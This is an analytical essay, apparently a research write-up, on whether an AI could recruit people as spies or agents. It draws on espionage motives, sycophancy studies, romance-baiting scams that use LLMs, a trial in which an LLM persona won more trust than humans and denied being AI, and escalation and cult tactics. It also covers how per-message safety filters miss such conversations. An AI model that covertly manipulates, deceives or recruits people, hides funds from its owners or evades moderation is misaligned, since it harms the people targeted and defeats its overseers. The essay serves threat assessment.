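MICE is poor at predicting who will agree to spy, because nearly everyone wants money and most people enjoy praise. Charney and Irvin point out that its categories are so broad that people make the behaviour fit the label, as in "Ames was greedy". Money and ideology could even count as ego, since both feed a person's self-image. Engelsberg Ideas notes that several of the motives usually apply to the same human agent, which may be true but makes it hard to imagine a spy who would prove the list wrong.

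Even a much better test would mostly flag loyal people, because spies are so rare. Suppose one in 10,000 people with clearances will eventually spy, and a test flags 90% of those future spies and 10% of everyone else. Among a million people with clearances, it would flag 90 future spies and 99,990 others, so only about one in 1,100 flagged people would be a future spy. These numbers are invented, but Charney and Irvin cite Carson Eoyang, who argued in 1994 that any screening by personality would wrongly reject loyal people and let some spies through.

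Project Slammer, a US government study, interviewed 30 imprisoned spies. Most hadn't considered espionage until they were already in positions of trust, so a test when they were hired would have found little.

A recruiter needs less from the MICE list than a security officer does. A recruiter who is already getting to know a candidate can use it as a reminder of what to listen for, and try a different appeal if the first one fails. There seem to be no published figures on whether recruiters who use the list recruit more people.

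An AI might learn about a person's crisis sooner than a case officer would. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### Money from an AI

Payment is the inducement that depends least on who offers it, because the recipient only has to believe that the money will arrive. An AI would need funds it could spend without its owners noticing, but that obstacle is more practical than psychological.

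Money alone may not hold people for long, if Felix was right about pensioners. People may also value money more when it comes from someone whose opinion matters to them. Ames wanted proof that he was a success, and Bergersen hoped for a partnership as well as cash. An AI posing as a company could also promise a career, though that would be a false flag recruitment.

### An AI as the cause

An AI could speak for a political or religious cause that already has followers. It could also become the cause itself by persuading people that it is conscious and that its makers are mistreating it.

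Some people have already come to believe that their chatbot is conscious, without any sign that an AI was trying to recruit them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 chat messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All 19 treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and the chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. Many users worried that their "conscious" chatbot would be erased. One tried to create a church, and another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die.

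These people were in serious distress, and the researchers chose them because things had gone wrong, so the study can't show how common such beliefs are or that the chatbots caused them. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a flattering model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Still, some people became intensely loyal to an AI through text alone. Such loyalty could motivate a recruit as strongly as loyalty to a foreign country, but someone delusional would probably be an erratic spy.

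### Flattery, grievance and recognition

There is much better evidence on flattery. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on some work.

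The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved. Those who got approval rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship than those who got disapproval. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the adviser but did not noticeably weaken the reply's effect on their judgement.

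The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much people were drawn to flattery and how much they were put off by criticism. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), written in Korean, describes an experiment with 438 people in which Braden Hall and William Hart included a chatbot with its ordinary settings. People liked it about as much as one told to validate them, and more than one that challenged them, although they felt they learned more from the one that challenged them. This suggests the ordinary chatbot already behaved much like the validating one. However, Lee also reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not merely to agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

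For a recruiter, the effect on grievances may matter more than the effect on vanity. Disgruntlement played a part for 30% of Herbig's latest group, and the spies in Project Slammer saw themselves as special and deserving people who had no better option. An employee with a grudge is in much the same position as Cheng's participants, in a dispute and wanting to hear that the other side is to blame. An AI that agreed with the employee every evening might prolong a resentment that a sensible friend would have eased. But Cheng's participants only changed their minds about apologising, and nobody has shown that the effect extends to breaking a law or keeping a secret for an AI.

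Using a flattering AI for longer may also change how people feel about dealing with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, and the flattering version made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. That would help a recruiter if it weakened ties to friends and family, which were weak among Galanter's joiners.

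Flattery can also put people off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users wrote about ChatGPT, reports that many found its compliments irritating and a waste of time. A good case officer would notice the irritation and stop flattering, and an AI could do the same if it paid attention to how people reacted to its praise.

Recognition is harder to supply than praise, because it has to come from someone who matters. Herbig means the satisfaction of advising an admired or powerful person, or of winning a better job. In Moore and colleagues' logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and one described an idea as the sort of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Yet Cheng's participants rated the same advice about one point higher for moral trust, on a seven-point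 scale, when they thought a human had written it. Praise from an AI would therefore count for more if the AI passed as an expert or an employer, unless the user already looked up to AI.

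## Building trust with a stranger through messages

Even a recruiter who knows exactly what a candidate wants must build trust before the candidate will act on it. Case officers build that trust over months of meetings, while romance-baiting gangs build it almost entirely in writing, as an AI recruiter would have to.

### From a wrong number to a fake investment

The insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues between 2022 and 2025 described much the same routine. In the Hook stage, a worker sends "wrong number" texts or writes from a dating profile, then asks about the stranger's life and finances. The team drops people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or never warm to the persona. The worker finds a reason to move everyone else to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site's moderators can't see the conversation.

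In the Line stage, the worker becomes part of the victim's day, asking about sleep and lunch, sharing the victim's interests and gradually revealing an invented past. The persona is usually rich and self-made, so investments come up naturally. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The gang chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it and it made her look as if she didn't need their money. If a victim insists on a video call, the gang uses face-swapping software or a stand-in.

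In the Sinker stage, the manager who takes over often lets the victim withdraw a little money from the fake trading site, then invents fees and account freezes when the victim tries to take out more.

A victim's doubts don't always end the scheme. One victim told researchers about refusing for a long time to invest because it looked risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for causing any discomfort. He then asked for help managing his own account and began talking about them both moving to the same city. The victim later said, "I fell into the trap gradually."

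### Who does the talking

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing figures that personnel staff confirmed. About 87% of the division, or roughly 260 people, worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 40 or so handled the Sinker, strategy, money laundering and the technical systems. The paper's headline claim that 87% of scam labour is ready for automation is therefore based on a single division. There is broader evidence for the handover to senior staff, which 127 of the 145 insiders described.

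The people who chat with victims, many of them trafficked, work from scripts and are trained in skills such as giving a victim "emotional value". So the gangs can evidently teach trust-building to people who never chose the job. They leave extraction to their most skilled staff, because it requires improvising and reading the victim's mood carefully, and a mistake could waste weeks of work. Asking someone to betray an employer is more like extraction than the daily chat, so an AI's success at the Line would not show that it could make that request.

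### What the gangs use AI for

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their messages, translate, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. One said, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English." Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Some gangs were also testing AI-written greetings, or having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once.

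No insider reported a gang that had fully automated the Line, let alone the whole fraud. The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. Gressel and colleagues expect this cost advantage to shrink as AI prices fall and police raid more compounds, but they expect people to keep control of the Sinker for longer.

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a fraud network, apparently in Cambodia, that OpenAI banned from ChatGPT. The network mostly used the model to translate chats with its targets. It often approached men over 40, many of them in medical jobs, by replying to their posts about golf. Many of the conversations failed, with targets calling it a scam or telling the scammer to leave them alone.

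A year later, another network had automated more of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a fake dating agency that advertised to Indonesian men with a taste for luxury. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT kept up the flirtation. The "receptionist" then handed him to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of invented tasks. The gang also used ChatGPT for daily reports estimating how much it could take from each victim at the end.

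The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts did much to attract targets, so the gang's success doesn't show how persuasive its chatbot was.

The latest case is less automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that mixed romance with fake investments, gambling and threats from people posing as police officers. Its workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to forge documents. Their managers used it to record staff debts and fines.

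These reports cover only gangs that OpenAI caught using its models. A gang running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would not appear in them. The reports show that partly automated romance fraud exists, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also directly compared an AI with humans. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a member of the university's staff and the other was an LLM, but the volunteers thought both were human. Of the 32 who enrolled, 10 dropped out, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries.

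Both partners had similar personas and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the LLM partner's messages, and GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so that later messages could refer to it. Other software made the timing and style of the messages look more human, and restarted the conversation after a long silence if the volunteer seemed open to it.

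At the end of the week, participants rated both partners on several scales. The table shows the LLM's lead on each scale in standard deviations, which measure how much the gap between the two partners varied across participants. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people in general trusted both kinds of partner equally.

| Measure | LLM's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
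| Feeling of connection | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The paper labels these leads *r*, which usually means a correlation, but they match its p-values only if they are standardised differences. If the gaps between each participant's trust in the LLM and in the human followed a bell curve, the overall result would mean that about three in four participants trusted the LLM more.

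On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% of participants and the humans 18%. Gressel and colleagues reported these figures in a December 2025 preprint and, unchanged, at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

### How much the trial can prove

The trust result is fairly solid for such a small study. Emotional trust and overall trust both have p-values below 0.01, the threshold under a strict correction for running five tests. The lead in overall trust could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations.

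The app result is much weaker. The percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people out of 22, which gives rough 95% intervals of 27–65% for the LLM and 7–39% for the humans. The paper calls the LLM's rate "significantly higher" but reports no test. Because every participant met both partners, a proper test would have to account for how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. The p-value would be about 0.03 if all four people who installed the app for the human also did so for the LLM, and about 0.18 if none of them did.

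The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the LLM a productivity tool, each with its own excuse. Some participants may simply have preferred the productivity tool. The researchers could have ruled this out by having each partner recommend each app to half the participants.

The human partners were also probably not a fair match for professional scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the LLM, which suggests that much of its advantage came from being attentive and available. One called it "a very good listener" and another said talking to it was "almost addictive". A human who put in the same effort might have closed some of the gap, but a gang would have to pay or force someone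 to do that, whereas boredom wouldn't make software less attentive.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real fraud. The volunteers had to keep talking every day, so the trial can't show how many would have ignored the first message. They also met the strangers through a university study, which probably made the strangers seem safer than someone texting from an unknown number. And installing an app is much less risky than sending a stranger your savings or your employer's secrets.

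Even so, the LLM kept up a false identity for a week with people who messaged it daily. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, the participant accepted an ordinary excuse about forgetfulness. One participant asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, but believed its claim to be typing between work projects. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do at least as well if they didn't refuse the role.

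Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as people reinterpret oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight may explain why the answer felt obvious afterwards, but 22 people guessing would almost never produce 20 correct answers. The partners must have differed in ways that participants could perhaps have spotted if they had known in advance that one might be an AI.

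Asking the LLM whether it was an AI would not have helped. The researchers gave the same kind of persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers revealed that the model was an AI.

### The Romeo officers

Spies have also used affection to get secrets, though mostly in person. During the Cold War, the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, sent men to West Germany to seduce women with access to government documents. According to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*, the service turned down 99% of candidates. It gave the rest false identities, and each man studied a particular woman's tastes and weaknesses before arranging to meet her as if by chance. Many of the women were secretaries in Bonn, the West German capital. A counter-espionage spokesman there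 said loneliness played a large part in the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy*.

*Women Agents in the East German State Security* (Müller-Enbergs and Friis, 2021) quotes a 1987 training manual that told recruiters to be gentle and empathetic and to spend a lot of time on a woman's interests and problems. The service expected that reaching the point of recruitment in the West could take two or three years, or longer. Much of what the manual asked for was patient listening, which participants also praised in the LLM.

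But affection often wasn't enough. Many women ended the relationship when the man asked them to spy, and the officers usually asked in a neutral country so that they could escape if it went badly. Some women who agreed stopped spying when the man disappeared, and refused to work with a replacement. The service therefore wanted the women to have other motives, such as sympathy for East Germany, to "stabilize" the bond.

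Gabriele Gast spied for East Germany inside West German intelligence for 17 years. Her spying began with an attachment to her East German contact, but he was not her only reason for continuing. Müller-Enbergs and Friis think her political convictions were a more lasting motive. The CIA's account, which doesn't name her, says she had fallen in love with the excitement of espionage.

Romeo cases were also rarer than their fame suggests. Müller-Enbergs and Friis cite a study of 499 agents whom German prosecutors investigated after reunification, which classed only seven as Romeo cases. Women made up 22% of the 499, so even if all seven were women, they were only about 6% of the women in the study. The true share may be higher, because the Stasi had filed those seven cases under ideology or false flag, and privacy rules bar researchers from much of the evidence on agents' private lives.

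A Romeo could also do things that are impossible through text. One NATO interpreter in Paris resisted three officers before falling for a fourth, who posed as a Danish intelligence officer. When guilt about the affair and the spying made her want to confess, the service sent an agent disguised as a priest to absolve her. It staged a fake wedding for another woman who wanted to marry her Romeo. An AI would need human helpers to stage deceptions like these.

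### Secrets sent through a dating site

David Slater gave American military secrets to someone he knew through a dating site. He was a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command in Nebraska and attended secret briefings on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America vs. David Franklin Slater* (2024), quotes messages from a correspondent who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine.

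The messages mixed affection with questions about his work. On 7 March 2022 the correspondent asked whether he thought an intelligence report about Russian troops was reliable. Four days later the correspondent wrote, "Dear, what is shown on the screens in the special room??" On 15 March the correspondent called him "my secret informant love". According to the indictment, he sent classified information about military targets on 28 March and about Russian capabilities on 13 April. He also passed on American officials' travel plans, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, an article from the Air Force's investigators.

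Slater pleaded guilty to conspiracy in July 2025. A judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000. AP's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years for sharing classified* (2025) reports that prosecutors dropped two other counts in exchange for the plea. In the indictment, those counts covered the disclosures of 28 March and 13 April.

Unlike a victim of romance baiting, Slater knew that he was breaking his employer's rules. He had taken courses on counterintelligence and the unauthorised disclosure of secrets in August 2021, about six months before the correspondence began. The indictment mentions no payment. He started sending secrets within about two months of the correspondence starting, whereas a Romeo might have spent years getting a target to do so.

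The case is strong evidence that text alone can produce a serious betrayal, since nothing in the quoted messages required the writer to have a body. But it is little help in estimating how often such approaches succeed, because nobody outside the investigation knows how many other people the correspondent wrote to, or who the correspondent was. Slater also appears to have thought he was helping a Ukrainian while the United States was supporting Ukraine, which may have made the disclosures feel less like treason.

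### Why filters see only a friendly chat

AI companies use automatic filters to detect harmful messages. To test whether these filters would detect romance baiting, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the Hook and the Line. Human experts checked 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers then ran every message through three filters and counted a conversation as flagged if any filter flagged any of its messages.

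| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The romance-baiting row overstates how well the filters worked. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so the true detection rate was zero. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classed a teasing remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

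OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, so it isn't surprising that they also missed the tax scams. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught most of the openly fraudulent conversations. A tax scam contains threats and demands for money, which a filter can recognise in a single message. The Hook and the Line contain neither, since a scammer and a real friend might both ask whether someone slept well.

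A whole conversation can provide much stronger evidence of a scam than any single message. Suppose a scammer is 2% more likely than a real friend to send each message. One message is then almost worthless as evidence, but 300 independent messages would multiply the odds of a scam by 1.02^300, or about 380. If one in a thousand conversations is a scam, the probability would rise from 0.1% to about 28%. Real messages aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a filter that judges each message separately gets none of it.

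Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns over time, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to money. A spy recruiter would be harder to spot this way, because the conversation might turn to the target's work, which genuine partners often discuss too. One company also rarely sees everything. In the fraud that OpenAI described in 2025, the first contact was on social media, the courtship moved to a private messaging app, and OpenAI saw only the lines that the scammers had its model write or translate.

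## From small requests to serious ones

Someone who trusts a recruiter may still refuse to break the law, so recruiters usually begin by asking for something harmless. Burkett gives the classic example of an employer's internal telephone directory, which isn't public but few employees would consider secret.

Handing over the directory shows that the candidate will do what the officer asks. It also sets a precedent, which the officer can later describe as the start of a useful exchange between two countries. Favours and payments add a sense of debt. Burkett says none of this has to involve blackmail. But each step gives the recruit more to hide, and someone who has already broken the rules can't easily ask the security office for advice.

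Burkett's most extreme example comes from the Korean War. Chinese interrogators got captured American airmen to admit that life in the United States wasn't perfect, then had them write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually claimed on film that they had dropped germ bombs, and many came to believe for a time that they had committed war crimes. Burkett says the interrogators did this without threats or torture, but the research he cites, by Albert Biderman, lists isolation, exhaustion, threats and the enforcement of trivial demands among their methods. The prisoners also couldn't walk away, whereas most candidates for espionage can.

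### Kuo's two sources

Tai Shen Kuo, the businessman who paid for Gregg Bergersen's gambling in Las Vegas, had an earlier source called James Fondren. According to Herbig, they met in the late 1990s at a country club in Louisiana. Fondren, a lieutenant colonel who had just left the US Air Force, hoped to build up his consulting business. Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend, supposedly an academic in Hong Kong, and paid him $800 to $1,500 for each. The friend actually worked for the Chinese government. Kuo took Fondren to China to play golf with the friend, and Kuo remained the business's only client.

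In 2001 Fondren went back to work for the government, at the Washington office of US Pacific Command, and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing the papers. The contact in China demanded more sensitive material, and some papers now contained information classified Confidential or Secret. Fondren stopped emailing the contact and dealt only with Kuo, which suggests he knew the work had become dangerous. By 2008 he had written 30 papers, which would have earned him between $24,000 and $45,000 at Kuo's rates.

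Fondren did much the same work at the end as at the beginning, but by then he had access to secrets. Refusing would have meant giving up his only client and disappointing a friend.

Bergersen already had access when Kuo met him in 2006, so Kuo had to escalate the requests themselves. After the dinners and trips, he asked to see open-source reports and plans from Bergersen's office, then restricted documents, then classified ones. In the FBI's hidden-camera video, Bergersen says he will go to jail if anyone finds out he shared a particular report, and Kuo promises to take only notes. Kuo then copied out large sections in a restaurant while Bergersen waited in the car. The FBI arrested both men in February 2008, at most about two years after they met.

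Chinese intelligence officers also began with paid writing when they recruited Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American graduate living in China. In 2004 he answered an advertisement for people to write "political papers". The woman who received his paper introduced him to two men, who met him many times and asked about his career plans. When Shriver asked them what they wanted, one answer was "we want you to get us some secrets or classified information". He agreed to look for a government job. He took the US Foreign Service examination twice and failed both times, but they paid him $10,000 for the first attempt and $20,000 for the second. They paid him another $40,000 when he applied to the CIA.

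Shriver said at his sentencing that by the time he realised what situation he was in, "it was too late". Yet he had never seen a classified document, and the men had told him what they wanted before he took most of their money. Herbig thinks he let himself be recruited "with his eyes open". The gradual approach may have made the decision easier, but Shriver knew he was making it.

### Iran's recruits in Israel

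Iran has tried a quicker version on Israelis, mostly through Telegram and other online platforms. *Graffiti, Bots and Bomb Plots* (Jones, 2025) reported that prosecutors had charged at least 33 people in seven months. Almost all had begun with graffiti, and many received hundreds of dollars for each act. Others started with milder tasks, such as photographing a supermarket product (IBTimes UK, *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*). In another case, a handler posing as a left-wing protester asked two young men to write comments critical of the government (All Israel News, *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring*).

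Vladislav Victorsson, a 30-year-old from Ramat Gan, allegedly went from graffiti to a murder plot in less than three months. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that he and his handler were first in contact in August 2024. The handler wrote to him in Hebrew, had him spray graffiti, hang posters, hide money and burn cars, and paid him about $5,000. Investigators say he knew he was working for Iran and agreed to kill a prominent person. According to JNS, the early tasks were allegedly tests of commitment, and police arrested him two days before the planned killing. Prosecutors indicted him on 14 October.

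Other cases escalate less steadily. Ynetnews' *How Iran built a spy ring in Israel* describes a man who photographed a nuclear scientist's home and then received an offer of $60,000 to murder the scientist and his family. The indictment says he agreed and hired four criminals, who drove away when they saw a security guard. The next day he went back to photograph the scientist's car, for $709. But when the handlers later asked him to put a tracking device in the car, he refused.

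Moti Maman, a 72-year-old from Ashkelon, and his handlers discussed killing the prime minister, the defence minister or the head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Ynetnews' *Spies among us* reports that when Maman said their security made this impractical, the conversation turned to easier targets, such as mayors. This is closer to what Burkett calls "rejection and retreat", in which the recruiter opens with a large request so that a smaller one then feels like a concession.

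The Jerusalem Post reports Shin Bet figures showing that Israel indicted 25 people for spying for Iran in 2025 and thwarted 120 incidents, and that plots rose 400% from 2024. Jones counts 33 people charged by July, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Israel had arrested nearly 100 people in two years, the youngest of them 13, according to Lior Shalev's Hebrew article for the Israeli site Mako, *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן. מה קרה להם מאז* (2026). The indictments suggest that most wanted quick money and didn't set out to betray the country. Courts had sentenced only eight, and the longest term was 13 and a half years. Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) reports six more arrests in December 2026, including that of a soldier.

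The most serious requests have usually failed. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, has documented at least 31 plots by Israelis whom Iran recruited, and none led to a successful assassination or targeted attack. An assassination would be hard to keep out of the news, so secrecy probably doesn't explain why none are known.

There seems to be no public count of people who did one small task and then stopped. Someone who photographed a shop shelf, took the money and blocked the handler would probably never appear in an indictment. The known cases therefore make a small task like graffiti look much more likely to lead to murder than it is.

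### The foot in the door

People tend to agree to a large request more often after agreeing to a small one. Psychologists call this the "foot-in-the-door effect", and they can count the people who refuse to go further.

*Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, reports the classic experiments. In the first, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the woman's cupboards and listing everything in them. Of the 36 women who received both requests, 53% agreed to the visit, compared with 22% of another 36 who received only the larger one. With groups that small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 9 to 52 percentage points.

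In the second experiment, an experimenter first asked people to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. Of these people, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of those who hadn't had the earlier request. When the first request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, nearly half agreed to the large sign, so the first request didn't have to be about the same subject.

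Later experiments found much weaker effects. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled 15 years of research in 1983, the average effect was small, and nearly half the studies found no effect or the opposite one. Other meta-analyses put the correlation between making the small request and getting the large one at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 58% of people agreeing to the large request after a small one, compared with 42% without it. The effect doesn't depend on a voice or a face. In a 2002 experiment conducted by email, Nicolas Guéguen found that students who had helped a stranger with a computer file were more willing to fill in a long questionnaire.

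### Changing people or sorting them

An effect this small can't turn an ordinary person into an arsonist, but it could still be useful to someone who approaches many people. Suppose 1,000 people would spray a slogan for money, and 10 of them would also burn a car if a stranger asked outright. A correlation of 0.15 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.8 when around half of people agree. If the same multiplier applied to arson, starting with graffiti would produce 18 arsonists instead of 10, and 982 people would still refuse. If it applied at each of four steps, there would be about 100 arsonists. But most of the experiments involved only one step, usually towards a harmless favour or a good cause, so nobody knows whether the effect builds up this way.

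Most of the apparent escalation could therefore come from sorting. Each task removes some of the people who would refuse the next one, until the handler is left with the few who were willing all along. In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, only about two-thirds of the women agreed to answer the soap questions, and none of those who refused later accepted the visit. About four in five of those who agreed to the questions also accepted the visit, but the fair figure is 53%, because it includes the women who refused the questions.

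Iran's recruiters seem to rely heavily on sorting. Gilad Cohen, a legal correspondent interviewed for Ynetnews' *Small jobs, quick cash*, says they approach many people rather than targeting a chosen few. The pay also rose with the seriousness of the task, from hundreds of dollars for graffiti to $60,000 for a murder, so some recruits may have agreed to more serious tasks simply because they paid more.

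Kuo was also choosing among people, since he had many friends and business contacts, and the published case describes only the sources who said yes. But sorting explains Bergersen's behavior less fully. He was visibly afraid of prison, yet he handed over the report after Kuo made the request sound smaller by promising to take only notes. It seems unlikely that he would have done the same at their first dinner.

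Starting small would help a recruiter even if it changed nobody's mind. Someone who refuses to photograph a street has much less to tell the police than someone who refuses to commit murder. The first payment also shows the recruit that the money is real.

Romance-baiting gangs use small withdrawals for much the same purpose. A victim who gets $100 back from a fake trading site thinks the site has passed a test, but the test is much less convincing than it seems because the gang can easily afford to pay. If, for illustration, 80% of fake sites and all real ones would pay out such a sum, a victim who started out thinking there was a 50% chance of fraud should still put it at 44%.

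Escalation could work better on real recruits than in experiments, because the recruits become complicit. The women in Palo Alto could refuse the second request without consequences, whereas someone who has burned cars for Iran can't go to the police without confessing. However, the man who hired the four criminals was already deeply compromised when he refused to plant the tracker. Having something to hide may discourage recruits from reporting their handler, but it may not make them obey.

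### What an LLM can get people to do

Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure what people say they believe, whereas a recruiter needs people to act. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, studied 1,035 people who had manipulative chats with GPT-4o, but recorded their beliefs only immediately afterwards.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model while it argued for one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. In the other, they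 gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

Afterwards, participants could take actions that they thought were real. The table shows the share who did.

| Action | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk a small bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Ask to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
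| Give up some of a bonus for a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Give up some of a bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Ask to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |

Only the investment and petition differences were statistically significant. The ten-point gain on the investment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, which is at the low end of the foot-in-the-door results. The model changed beliefs much more than actions. Among people who had first preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 35% after reading the cards.

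The comparison also can't show how the model compares with a human persuader. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investment. If so, some of the gain came from the format. The bonus was only about a dollar in Britain and the United States, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to requests that could lose them their jobs.

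Telling the model to manipulate made little difference to what people did. In the policy chats, it used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when told to and 9% when not, yet almost the same share of people signed the petition in both cases. The model had less success when it appealed to fear or guilt, though this could be because it used these appeals more on people who were already resisting.

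The app request in Gressel and colleagues' trial followed a week of friendly messages, which is closer to how a recruiter works, but it was still a single harmless request. Neither experiment tested whether an LLM could lead someone from a small favour to a serious one. An AI could send the kind of messages that Victorsson received and keep track of what thousands of people had already agreed to do. But if escalation works mainly by sorting out who is willing, most of those people would drop out before the serious requests, and those who remained might not have useful access.

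## How cults win members and keep them

Someone who moves into a cult's housing lives with people who all share its beliefs, so a doubt that an old friend might have encouraged meets with disapproval. Iran's recruits in Israel, by contrast, lived among people who would have been appalled by their work, and they could quit by blocking a number on Telegram.

### What a group adds

Unlike a lone recruiter, a cult can have twenty people befriend a newcomer at once, which critics of cults call "love bombing". A full timetable of work, worship and meetings then leaves little time for friends outside the group, and after a few months the new member may have few of them left.

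The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who studied a Christian commune called the Bruderhof, theorized that members' self-esteem comes to depend on belonging (theory reprinted in Zablocki, 2005). In his account, most of their ties are inside the group, they dread weakening any of them, and fellow members are almost interchangeable to them. A member who is attached to the whole group in this way will take instructions from whoever it sends, so a cult avoids a problem that intelligence services have with human agents who are loyal to a single officer.

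An employee who resigns usually keeps a home, a family and some savings, but a cult member who has handed over all three may lose everything at once by leaving. Zablocki calls these losses "exit costs" and defines them as the size of the bribe it would take to get the person to leave.

### Lifton's eight themes

The best-known description of such a group comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied the "thought reform" that Chinese Communists imposed on prisoners and intellectuals. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, set out eight themes for judging whether any other environment resembles it:

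- Milieu control: the group controls what members see, hear, read and say, and tries to control what they tell themselves.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders engineer behaviour and feelings that seem to arise spontaneously, in the name of a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: everything is either good or evil, so members always fall short and feel guilty.
- The cult of confession: members must keep confessing, sometimes to things they haven't done.
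- The "sacred science": the doctrine is both holy and scientifically certain, so a critic is wicked as well as wrong.
- Loading the language: stock phrases end an argument before it starts. In China, "bourgeois mentality" could dismiss almost any wish for a private opinion.
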